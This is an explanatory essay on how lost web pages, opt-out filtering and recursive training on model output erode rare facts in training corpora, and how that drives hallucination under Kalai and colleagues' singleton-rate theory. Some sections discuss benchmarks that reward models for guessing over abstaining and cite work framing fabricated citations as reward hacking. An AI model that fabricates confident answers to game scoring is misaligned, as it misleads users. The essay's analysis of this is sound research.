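Salon had already closed its discussion forum, Table Talk, on June 10, 2011, after 16 years and with less than a month's notice. Volunteers from Archive Team, a group that copies websites before they disappear, asked members to save threads as fast as they could. Archive Team's page *Salon Table Talk* describes the forum's software as "hysterically hostile to outside forces", but the volunteers managed to copy the forum, and the threads can be downloaded from the Internet Archive. The forum's old address now redirects to a farewell article on salon.com, so a survey that counts any working redirect as a live page would miss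 the closure.

Both parts of Salon survived because people noticed that they were about to disappear. The magazine had three decades of readers, and the forum had members who cared enough to save threads by hand. Cases like these get written up, but when a small company switches off its database of pump specifications, it posts no closure notice, and often nobody outside the firm knows that the database is gone. The published cases therefore make rescue look more common than it probably is. They help explain how a particular loss or rescue happened, but even a large collection of them can't establish what share of closed sites somebody saved.

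Yahoo Groups came closer to a complete loss. The service had hosted mailing lists since 2001, many of them for collectors, repairers and family historians. In October 2019 Yahoo announced that it would delete everything members had posted. Volunteers again tried to copy the lists in time, but many groups were open only to members, and Yahoo's owner, Verizon, shut down accounts the volunteers were using to join them. The volunteers saved part of the material, but messages in private groups that nobody copied are gone. Because crawlers could never open those pages, the link rot figures won't include this loss.

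## Theory of rare facts and confident errors

The closure of a site like Yahoo Groups removes a fact from future training data only if no other page states it. Suppose that each page stating a fact has the same probability p of never reaching a training corpus, for whatever reason, and that losing one page makes losing another no more likely. All k copies go missing with probability p^k, so the chance that the fact survives is

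1 − p^k

If each page is lost independently with probability p = 0.25, a fact on one page has a 75% chance of surviving, compared with 94% for a fact on two pages and 98% for a fact on three. These figures illustrate the formula and are not estimates of real losses. Pew's 25% share of dead pages can't be used as p, because Common Crawl has copies of those pages.

### Copies that disappear together

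The formula fails when the copies share a website. If the retired engineer gives a belt tension on three of his own pages and his hosting lapses, all three go offline on the same day. If a fifth of sites close, and each page on a surviving site has a further 6.25% chance of going missing, any single page still has a 25% chance of being lost. A fact with copies on three different sites then has a 98% chance of surviving, but one with three copies on the same site has only an 80% chance.

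Different sites can also be vulnerable to the same problem, such as Newfold Digital's block on Common Crawl's crawler. A quality filter that rejects one page about card sorters will probably reject similar pages on other sites.

Facts are also less likely to survive when some kinds of page are more fragile than others and a fact's copies are all on the same kind. Suppose half of all pages have a 5% chance of loss and the other half a 45% chance, for an average of 25%. If a fact's three copies are always on pages of the same kind, the fact disappears 4.6% of the time, about three times as often as the formula predicts. Facts about old machinery tend to be on small hobby sites, so using an average p in the formula gives an upper limit on their survival.

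Three mirrors of the engineer's page protect it well against loss, but after developers remove duplicates, the belt tension appears only once in the corpus.

### Facts that appear only once

Counting the facts that appear only once in a corpus is a way to estimate how much the corpus lacks. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the first 100 birds on a birdwatcher's list are the only ones of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Facts in a random sample of text follow the same rule.

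Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this rule to put a lower limit on how often certain models produce hallucinations (plausible but false statements). They considered arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a pattern, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday. In their idealized setting, the world doesn't change, and each training document is an independent random draw that contains at most one arbitrary fact, which is always true. False statements of the same kind far outnumber true ones, and the training text gives no reason to prefer one unseen statement to another.

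The limit also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability appear in real text about that often. Pretraining, the first stage of training, pushes a model toward calibration because it rewards accurate prediction of text. Developers then adjust the resulting base model in a second stage, post-training.

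With at least 99% probability, a base model's hallucination rate on such facts is at least

(facts that appear once / n) − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny for a web-sized corpus and a kind of fact with many false alternatives.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and to training text that sometimes says "I don't know". They define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. Again with at least 99% probability,

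error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of wrong answers that a question can have, which is 364 for a birthday, and δ measures miscalibration. In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The formula divides the number of facts that appear once by the number of training examples, not by the number of distinct facts as that wording could suggest, so the rate is lower whenever some facts repeat.

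### Why a calibrated model must err

The proof uses the language model to sort statements into true and false. A statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, which is one divided by the number of possible false statements. The test set is half true statements and half random false ones. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate on this sorting test.

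If the sorter accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above the threshold and will sometimes generate it. If the sorter rejects a true statement, the model gives that statement too little probability. A calibrated model still gives the right total probability to the group of statements below the threshold, so the missing probability goes to other statements in that group, nearly all of them false.

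If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, nothing the model learned depends on that date, so the proof can treat it as drawn at random after training. On such questions the sorter can only guess, and it is wrong half the time. Doubling that gives an error rate equal to the share of questions whose answers the corpus lacks. Nobody can count those questions directly, but by Turing's rule their share is close to the singleton rate, which a developer can measure.

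The limit can't be much higher, because a calibrated model can have an error rate of about the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues describe one that memorizes every answer in its training data and guesses at random on everything else.

The theorem applies even to the memorizing model, which answers every singleton correctly and makes mistakes only on facts missing from its corpus. Experiments are needed to determine whether a real model learns a fact from a single document, but the theorem holds either way.

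### A corpus that loses a quarter of its copies

Suppose a corpus contains 1,600 facts of one kind, with 1,000 stated once, 400 twice and 200 three times, for a total of 2,400 statements. If each statement has an independent 25% chance of disappearing, the expected result is as follows.

| Copies before the loss | Facts | No copy left | One copy left | Two or three left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 250 | 750 | 0 |
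| Two | 400 | 25 | 150 | 225 |
| Three | 200 | 3 | 28 | 169 |
| Total | 1,600 | 278 | 928 | 394 |

About 278 facts disappear, 250 of which had only one copy. Another 178 facts drop to a single copy, so the number of singletons falls from 1,000 to 928. But singletons rise from 62.5% to about 70% of the remaining facts. The theorem's singleton rate, which divides by the number of statements instead, rises from 41.7% (1,000 of 2,400) to 51.6% (928 of 1,800).

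The deleted statements help to explain the 51.6%. Of the 600 that disappeared, about 309, also 51.6%, concerned a fact that the corpus no longer contains. The two percentages always agree when the loss is random, so a developer with only the surviving 1,800 statements could estimate from the singletons that about half of the missing statements concern facts absent from the corpus.

The theorem gives no useful limit for a corpus this small, because at N = 1,800 the third term alone is about 1.9 and the limit falls below zero. If every number in the example were a million times larger and the facts were birthdays, the two correction terms would total about one percentage point. A perfectly calibrated base model would then get at least 50.6% of questions wrong, compared with at least 40.8% before the loss. Both figures describe an imaginary corpus and assume that people ask about each fact as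 often as the text mentions it.

The bound covers errors on facts with no surviving copy, meaning the 278 that disappeared and any the corpus never contained. Errors on the 928 singletons or better-documented facts would be additional.

When losses aren't random, the bound can fail to reflect any of the damage. Suppose that all 1,000 one-copy facts were on a single specialist site, and that the site closed before any crawler reached it. The corpus would have 600 facts left, each with two or three copies, so its singleton rate would be zero and the theorem would set no lower limit on errors. A developer who saw the rate fall might conclude that the corpus had improved. Users could still ask about the 1,000 lost facts, which would be missing from the model's training data. The theorem doesn't cover those questions because it applies only when questions come from the same distribution as the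 training text. Kalai and colleagues treat a mismatch between the two as a separate cause of error.

### What "I don't know" changes

The bound applies only to calibrated models, so a model can avoid it by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know". It never errs, but it is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, makes the same point against the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. In the scaled-up example, a model that made no errors would need a δ of at least about 0.5, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

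Adding more "I don't know" answers to the training text wouldn't be enough to make a base model abstain when it lacks the answer. A calibrated base model abstains about as often as people do in its training text, whether or not it has seen the answer. If people reply "I don't know" to 30% of questions of some kind, the model can abstain on 30% of the questions it has no answer for and guess at the other 70%. It has to learn in post-training to abstain because it lacks the answer.

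*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports small simulations in which the hallucination rate rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts that appeared once. Miao and Kearns then deliberately made their models less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate.

A loss of calibration isn't always an improvement, because a model can score badly on δ after becoming overconfident as well as after learning to abstain. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that post-training tends to make models' confidence less reliable even when it makes their answers more accurate.

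Another objection to the theory is that many specialist facts are only partly arbitrary. A mechanic who knew the belt's width and the motor's power could narrow down the engineer's missing belt tension, and a model might do the same. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their assumptions may fail for facts that follow some pattern. They add that real documents each contain many facts, which could push the true minimum below their limit. Their version of calibration also takes too much computation to measure for many models, so it is hard to check how closely a real model meets the condition.

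The theory also can't explain some well-known errors, such as the references that models have often invented. Most books and articles appear on many pages, including their authors' CVs, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles, in which case extra copies wouldn't always prevent errors.

### Tests that reward guessing

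Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks an answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Suppose a model reliably answers 70 questions on a 100-question test and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those 30 questions, it scores 70. If it guesses, on average it scores 73 and gives 27 false answers. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would score 46 on average and abstaining would still score 70.

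Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used evaluations. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave a little. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, then answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than t sure of its answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and a model that is exactly 90% sure has an expected score of zero whether it answers or abstains.

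In the *Nature* version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four models answer 4,326 factual questions. They then tried a simple safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to 9%, but it also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%, so a ranking by accuracy would favor the version without it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested for wrong answers.

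Changing how benchmarks are scored might not affect training much. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that benchmark scores mainly influence which models developers release, and shape training directly only when a benchmark is also used as training data. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues blame both missing knowledge and bad incentives but don't separate the two by experiment. Their theory therefore can't predict how many of a model's false answers would remain if every benchmark gave credit for abstaining.

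Penalizing errors during training can lead to an "abstention trap". *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes this problem, which other researchers had already encountered. Once a model abstains on nearly every attempt at a question, all its attempts earn the same reward, so it has nothing to learn from them.

Web search helps when a page is missing from the corpus but still online. If the page is dead, a search may find nothing, and tests that give no credit for abstaining still reward the model for guessing. A user who asks about the engineer's sorter might then get an invented belt tension instead of "I don't know", and even a model that abstains correctly can't supply the real value.

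### Training on text that models wrote

Language models now write some of the pages that crawlers collect, so their text partly replaces the human text that disappears. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) credits Shumailov and colleagues (2024), among others, with showing that repeated training on model output can erode rare content and diversity, an effect researchers call model collapse.

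A simple calculation shows why rare facts disappear first. Suppose a model writes a new corpus as large as the one it learned from, and states each fact as often, on average, as its training text did. By chance alone, a fact with one copy will be missing from the new corpus about 37% of the time (e^−1), and a fact with three copies about 5% of the time (e^−3). If the next model learns only from that corpus, it can't recover the missing facts. After three such rounds, there is a 63% chance that the one-copy fact has disappeared and a 25% chance that the three-copy fact has. For a fact with 30 copies, the chance is less than one in a million.

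The calculation leaves out false statements. A calibrated base model invents answers where its corpus has gaps, and the next corpus would contain those inventions. Many would appear only once, so they would look like rare facts. The singleton rate bound assumes that the training text has no errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when it does.

*SynthSentry* (2026) summarizes theoretical work that finds a similar pattern, in which collapse cuts off the rare end of the distribution instead of weakening everything evenly. The paper also notes that language models can lose factual accuracy while their text stays fluent, which would make the loss hard to notice. *ForTIFAI* (2025) partly attributes collapse to overconfident predictions of common words, which can dominate training at the expense of rarer patterns.

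Later work suggests that total collapse is avoidable. The calculation assumes that each model learns only from the previous model's output, but developers can keep their old data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* notes that the outcome also depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the size of the corpus changes. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies in which adding new model output to the existing real and synthetic data, instead of replacing that data, prevented complete collapse.

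This means developers who combine new web crawls with Common Crawl's old files are much safer than those who train only on recent pages.

*Context Collapse* (2026) lists definitions of model collapse that range from any increase in average error to the disappearance of rare data. A model could avoid collapse by most of these definitions and still lose rare facts, since they contribute little to average error.

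Filtering out poor text can make the loss worse. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied organizations that can't pool their data, such as groups of hospitals, and that judge new samples against their own incomplete records. They proved that this kind of selection discards rare but valid cases and speeds up collapse. They didn't study web corpora, but a filter trained on pages that Reddit users upvoted also relies on an incomplete reference, so it could reject the engineer's notes and keep a fluent, model-written page about antique office machines.

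## Training experiments with sources removed

Kalai and colleagues proved their limit on errors for an idealized model. Researchers can test what a real model loses when pages go missing by training two otherwise identical models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus with some pages removed, and asking both the same questions. Training a large model twice is expensive, so most of these experiments use models with a few hundred million to a few billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Models that small learn few rare facts even from the full corpus, so the loss of one is hard to measure.

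### The documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy depends on the number of documents that support an answer. They used software to identify the people, places and things mentioned in 2.1 terabytes of training text. For each question in a trivia test, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer. If the question asks where Dante was born, the count includes every document that mentions both Dante and Florence.

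BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten training documents matched a question and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. That is a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in matching documents.

The counts are rough, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. In a check of 300 matches, a third of the documents had enough information to answer the question and 40% had nothing useful. When people answered a second set of questions with the source text in front of them, they did best on the ones with the fewest documents, which suggests that those questions are not harder in themselves.

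To test whether matching documents in the training data make a model more accurate, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl. They grouped the trivia questions by number of matching documents, took 100 from each group, deleted every document that matched those questions and retrained the model. This removed about 30% of C4. The 100 questions with one to ten matches account for at most 1,000 of the deleted documents, so nearly all of the deleted text concerned well-known subjects.

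The retrained model did much worse on the well-documented questions. Its accuracy on the rare ones barely changed, because the original model had already answered most of them wrong. The retrained model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. The experiment had no control model trained on a corpus with 30% of its text removed at random.

The result for rare facts doesn't show that removing their sources is harmless. If the retired engineer's belt tension appears on only one page, a model of this size probably gets it wrong whether or not the page is in the corpus, so the experiment measures no loss. A model that could learn the value from one page would lose it if that page were removed.

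Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend across the BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters, several million times as many as the largest BLOOM, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is a very long extrapolation from 2022 models. They also doubted that more text of the same kind would help much. Document counts for the trivia questions had rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 across five corpora, so a fact that is scarce in one corpus is probably scarce in the others. Giving the model relevant Wikipedia passages along with the question helped, especially with rare facts.

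### Models trained without opted-out sites

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) examines how much performance a model loses when its developers respect robots.txt. It defines the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between models trained with and without the sites that opted out.

Researchers removed from the FineWeb-Edu corpus every site whose robots.txt file in January 2025 barred all crawlers or any of eleven associated with AI. Common Crawl, the source of the corpus, obeys these files when it visits a site, so the removed text came from sites that had added a ban later or that barred other crawlers but not Common Crawl's. The removed text made up 8% of the tokens. The sites that lost the most documents were mainly about news, science and technology, and health, but the mix of subjects in the corpus barely changed.

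In the first of two designs, Fan and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. One used the full corpus and another the filtered corpus. For the third, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which cut about another 4% of the tokens. Across ten general benchmarks, the full-corpus model averaged 42.5% and the filtered-corpus model 42.8%. Removing the news publishers as well changed the average by no more than 0.2 points.

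Several of the scores were close to what guessing would earn:

| Benchmark | Full corpus | Opted-out sites removed | News publishers also removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional exams) | 32.0% | 32.0% | 31.8% | 25% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 27.4% | 26.0% | 25.4% | 25% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8% | 20.2% | 20.6% | 20% |
| Winogrande (resolving ambiguous sentences) | 52.2% | 57.5% | 55.2% | 50% |

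The model trained on the filtered corpus scored more than five points higher on Winogrande, but this is almost certainly noise, since removing news and health sites shouldn't make a model better at resolving ambiguous sentences. Without Winogrande, the average score is 41.4% for the full corpus and 41.1% for the filtered one, so the filtered corpus looks better only because of that benchmark.

Judging by the trend for BLOOM, a larger gap was never likely. If a corpus loses 8% of the documents on every subject, ten points per tenfold change implies a drop of 10 × log₁₀(1/0.92), or about 0.4 points. Even a 25% loss implies a drop of only about 1.2 points. Trivia questions mostly concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 matching documents, so most of those facts still have plenty of copies after a moderate loss. A fact found in only one document disappears if that document is lost, but general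 benchmarks seldom include such facts.

Fan and colleagues also used Pinocchio, a test that sorts factual questions by type. The model trained on the full corpus did noticeably better on questions drawn from tables, lists and databases, and on false claims written to mislead models. Fan and colleagues suggest that tables are common in the scientific and biomedical pages that opted out, and that newspaper articles help models resist false claims. But the model trained without the 1,158 news publishers did no worse on questions about politics or facts that change over time, where newspapers ought to matter most.

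### Sites restored late in training

The second design takes less compute because the models share most of their training. Fan and colleagues took a model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered text and trained it on another 100 billion, gradually reducing the size of each update. One version continued on filtered text alone. In each of the others, they put back one group of removed sites: ten news sites, nine medical sites, or six mathematics and science sites.

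| Text in the last phase | PubMedQA (biomedical research) | Specialist facts (Pinocchio) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered text only | 61.4% | 44.5% |
| With news sites | 61.2% | 44.7% |
| With medical sites | 63.0% | 46.9% |
| With mathematics and science sites | 61.6% | 45.6% |

The specialist facts come from public health and science. Restoring the medical sites raised both scores, by 1.6 and 2.4 points. Restoring unrelated sites moved these and the other test scores by up to about a point in either direction, so the gains from the medical sites exceed the visible noise, but not by much.

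A shorter version of the experiment, with 90 billion tokens of filtered text and a last phase of 10 billion, gave weaker results. The medical sites raised the specialist score from 41.5% to 42.1% and lowered the PubMedQA score from 57.4% to 57.0%. The medical gap is likely to be real, but its size is uncertain because each condition had a single training run.

The comparison between subjects is also uneven, because the medical sites contained about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for the news sites and 1.4 billion for the mathematics and science sites. The small amount of news text may partly explain why restoring it showed no clear effect. All three groups together hold only about 3% of the text that the filter removed, so the experiment provides little evidence about the thousands of smaller sites that make up the rest.

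Text added late in training may also affect the model more than the same text spread through the whole run, because the model has less time to forget it. This design, which Fan and colleagues present as an approximation of the compliance gap, could therefore overstate the gain from the medical sites.

### Copies on other sites

Fan and colleagues believe that removing news sites had so little effect because other sites repeat the same facts and often the same words. To check, they looked for documents that share a run of 50 consecutive words or word fragments with a New York Times article. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents did, including the Times's own pages, and 0.267% still did after the filter removed those pages. Many of the remaining matches were on personal blogs that had reprinted Times articles.

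These rates don't show what share of the articles survived, because ten blogs could reprint the same article. For Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, most of the remaining matches were pages that quoted the same third source, such as a poem by Edgar Allan Poe.

Fan and colleagues then had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from Times articles. The model trained on the full corpus got 28.9% right and the model trained on the filtered corpus got 27.5%, while guessing would score 25%. They read this as a loss of specific knowledge, but the evidence is thin. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, as large as the difference between the two scores. Another model, trained on filtered text and then on the full corpus for its last 10 billion tokens, scored 26.9%, lower than the model trained entirely without the opted-out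 pages.

The questions were also a poor test of what only the Times had published. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, answered 91.7% of them correctly without the articles. It may have learned the facts from copies or other reporting, or worked out some answers from the options.

Opted-out sites are therefore a poor stand-in for lost specialist pages. Well-known publishers opt out far more often than small sites do, and blogs, agencies and encyclopedias repeat the publishers' material. Few people would have copied the engineer's notes. Measuring almost no gap when large publishers are removed doesn't show that removing the same number of tokens from small expert sites would matter as little.

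### Apertus

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of filter to much larger models. The two open Apertus models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and were built mainly by two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They were trained on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English.

The team ranked websites by how much text they contribute to the FineWeb corpora and took the top million English domains and the top million non-English ones. They downloaded each site's robots.txt file as of January 2025. If a site barred AI crawlers, they removed its text from every crawl since 2013, even those made when the site allowed crawling. They estimated that this removed 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens.

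If a site's robots.txt file wasn't available, the team kept its text. The filter therefore removed a newspaper's articles from 2015 if the newspaper opted out in 2024, but kept every page from a site that had gone offline. The filter would have kept the engineer's dozen pages whether or not they were still online, because they would have been too few to put his site on the list of top domains. For old pages, a retroactive opt-out filter has almost the opposite effect to link rot, because it removes text only from sites that are still online.

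The Apertus team reports that its model was the strongest fully open model on multilingual benchmarks at its release and sometimes outperformed models whose developers publish the weights but not the training data. This is good evidence that developers can respect opt-outs and still build a competitive model. The comparison doesn't measure the compliance gap, because the rival models also differ in architecture, languages and training. For example, the Apertus models were trained with an unusual objective that skips about 2% of the tokens to stop them from reciting their sources.

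### How often a model must see a fact

It is hard to count how often a fact appears in web text, so Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, including one about a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. They mixed between zero and 1,000 varied documents about each fact into the training text. Models with 360 million parameters did no better than guessing on facts absent from their training text. Accuracy rose roughly logarithmically with the number of documents, so each additional document helped less than the one before.

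The main purpose of the study was to find out whether a document in one language helps a model answer in another. For a model trained on languages A and B, Gaber and colleagues fitted the line

accuracy in A = α + β_A × N_A + β_B × N_B

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of documents about the fact in each language. The ratio β_B/β_A gives the value of a document in B compared with one in A. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian, and it reached only 5.9% in a model with 7 billion parameters. At 0.9%, a model would need about 110 Arabic documents to learn as much as it would from one more in English. If a German page on card sorters disappears and only an English translation survives, a small model may learn almost nothing from it that it can use in German.

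Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, found the same weakness when they continued training an English model on Persian text with material about 500 real facts removed. The mildest version removed only sentences that mention both a fact's subject and its answer, about 0.6% of the Persian tokens. The strictest removed every sentence that mentions the subject. After the strictest removal, the model could not recall in Persian most of the facts it had learned in English.

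Oji and colleagues also trained the control model that the C4 experiment lacked. They removed a comparable amount of text at random from its training data but kept every sentence that mentions a chosen fact's subject or answer. Comparing this model with the others separates the effect of losing facts from the effect of training on less text.

The mildest removal left enough hints in the remaining text for the model to pick some right answers. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Rewriting History*. They took a model saved partway through training, edited the documents that seemed to support a fact, and repeated the next stretch of training. Removing the matching documents did not always stop the model from learning the fact. A model may therefore still have a fair chance on a multiple-choice question after losing the one page that states the answer. Other pages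 contain fewer hints about a specialist detail, such as a belt tension in newtons, than about a poet's birthplace.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained twelve models on English Wikipedia alone and labeled the people, places and things in every passage, so they didn't have to guess which documents matched a fact. Larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages. For rarer facts, going from 170 million to 1 billion parameters made little difference, which fits the earlier results for BLOOM. But frequency wasn't the only factor, since the largest model learned some facts from ten passages or fewer and forgot some that had appeared more than 1,000 times.

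A model can forget a fact during training, answering correctly at one point and wrongly later, so there is no fixed number of documents that teaches a fact. *Facts in Stats* summarizes earlier work in which each exposure to an invented fact slightly strengthened the model's recall, but the gain faded unless the fact came up again. For this reason, *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures recall as a function of the number of encounters instead of looking for the moment a model learns a fact.

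Models learn rare subjects poorly even when a developer deliberately trains on them. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes training existing models further on new documents. The models briefly learned new facts about common names and then forgot them, but learned little or nothing about rare names. In one long run, the model kept getting better at predicting the text, but its recall of facts peaked after three to five passes through the documents and then collapsed.

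Models also learn more from different accounts of a fact than from repetitions of one sentence. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on one repeated statement often gave answers that were only approximately right, and their accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. Models trained on varied examples could use the facts more flexibly. A second engineer's own account of the sorter would therefore help a model more than an exact mirror of the first engineer's page, even if developers did not remove the mirror as a duplicate.

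### Separate storage for rare facts

The review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* notes that larger models perform better on average but still fail on rare and specialized knowledge. One likely cause is that every training document changes the same parameters in a standard model, so millions of pages on other subjects overwrite what the model learned from a few pages on a rare one.

Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, tested a remedy at Apple. Their software sorts 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 groups, then keeps splitting each group into 16 smaller ones until there are four levels, with 65,536 groups at the lowest. Each group has its own block of parameters, called a memory. During training, the system finds a document's group at each level, loads the matching memories and updates them together with a small central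 model. This way, pages on astronomy can't overwrite the memories for office machinery. When a user asks a question, the system uses the question's text to choose which memories to load.

A central model with 160 million parameters, which drew 18 million more from a memory bank of 4.6 billion, performed about as well as a standard model more than twice its size. The gain was largest for rare facts. Pouransari and colleagues asked models for the atomic numbers of the chemical elements, grouped by how often each element appears in the training text. For the elements that appear least often, a standard model with 1.4 billion parameters got 17% right, and adding memories equal to about 10% of its parameters raised that to 83%.

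Even the rarest elements appear in every periodic table, so this test shows that a model can retain facts that are fairly uncommon in its training text, which is much easier than learning a fact from a single page. Memories also can't supply information that was missing from the training text.

If later models can retain facts that appear in only a handful of documents, losing those documents will start to affect their answers. If a model would not have retained a belt tension from an engineer's page, leaving that page out of its training data does not make its answers worse.

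### Pages that actually died

In all the removal experiments above, researchers chose what to remove by subject or by a site's crawling rules. A search for such experiments found none that removed pages that had gone offline and trained a model on the rest.

The closest comparison is between models trained on different years of the web. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, used eight 4-billion-parameter models that were identical except that each was trained on pages from a different crawl year between 2017 and 2024. They gave all eight the same benchmark questions with the correct answers and measured how well each model predicted the text. Each question's score was the standard deviation of these measurements across the eight models, divided by their average.

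Su and colleagues used the score to study how other models learn. By the end of training, other models did better on the questions where the yearly models disagreed most, by 7.3 points on average after correcting for guessing. Part of that advantage came from differences in difficulty. The experiment can't show what was lost with dead pages, because the yearly crawls also differ in which new pages had appeared and which sites the crawler visited. Each crawl also contains many old pages.

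A researcher could still use the same models for a quick first test. They could find pages in the 2017 crawl that had gone offline by 2018, write questions from them, and compare the 2017 model's answers with those of the later models. If the later models did worse on these questions than on questions from pages that stayed online, the loss of the pages would be the likely reason.

A proper experiment would take a corpus with stored text, request every address again, delete the pages that no longer load, and train a model on the rest. The German university corpus that Idahl and colleagues built would suit this, because many of its addresses are dead and the archive still holds their text. A second model would need to be trained on the same corpus with an equal amount of text removed from live pages on similar subjects. Without it, researchers could not tell whether the dead pages contained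 anything special or the first model had just trained on less text.

Researchers would have to draw the test questions from the dead pages and discard any that a model can answer without the page, because DeepSeek-R1 easily answered questions about Times articles it hadn't been given. The saved checkpoints that Nadkarni and colleagues use could reduce the computation, because only part of the training would need to run twice. The model would still have to be large enough to learn from a few documents, or the experiment would repeat the C4 result and show no loss among rare facts.

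Even this experiment would cover only pages that somebody copied before they went offline. Nobody has the text of the other pages, so they couldn't be included in the full corpus.

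## Tests of released models on rare facts

Outsiders can rarely retrain a commercial model with some pages removed from its training data, but they can ask released models about subjects of varying obscurity and check which answers are wrong.

Mallen and colleagues popularized this kind of test in 2023 with PopQA, a set of about 14,300 short questions, such as where a person was born. They took the facts from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. Models answered reliably from memory only when the subject was popular.

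*RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the questions into three groups by popularity. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, got 50% right in the most popular group, 36% in the middle group and 23% in the rarest. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, got 30%, 22% and 12%. Current models would probably do much better in all three groups.

Page views only roughly indicate how many documents state a fact, which is what matters in training. A minor bishop's page may get few views even though he appears in hundreds of church histories. A subject without a Wikipedia page, such as the retired engineer's card sorter, can't appear in PopQA.

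### References on common and rare topics

A wider test shows the same decline in much newer models. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They estimated how common each topic was by counting the works about it in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarship. The counts ranged from about 1.2 million for climate change to 32 for preventing school dropout in rural areas.

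Software compared each reference with scholarly databases and scored how well its title, authors, year and other details matched a real work. Smith and colleagues multiplied that score by a rating for relevance, so a perfect reference got 1 and an invented one got close to 0. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, averaged 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Scores rose with the number of works on the topic for 37 of the 38 models.

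For 16 models of known size, they fitted the formula

score = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The score is 0.5 when the expression in brackets is zero. By this formula, a model with 70 billion parameters needs a topic with about 220,000 works to reach 0.5, while a model with 405 billion needs only about 780. Size and topic together explain 60% of the variation in scores, so individual models can be far from the curve.

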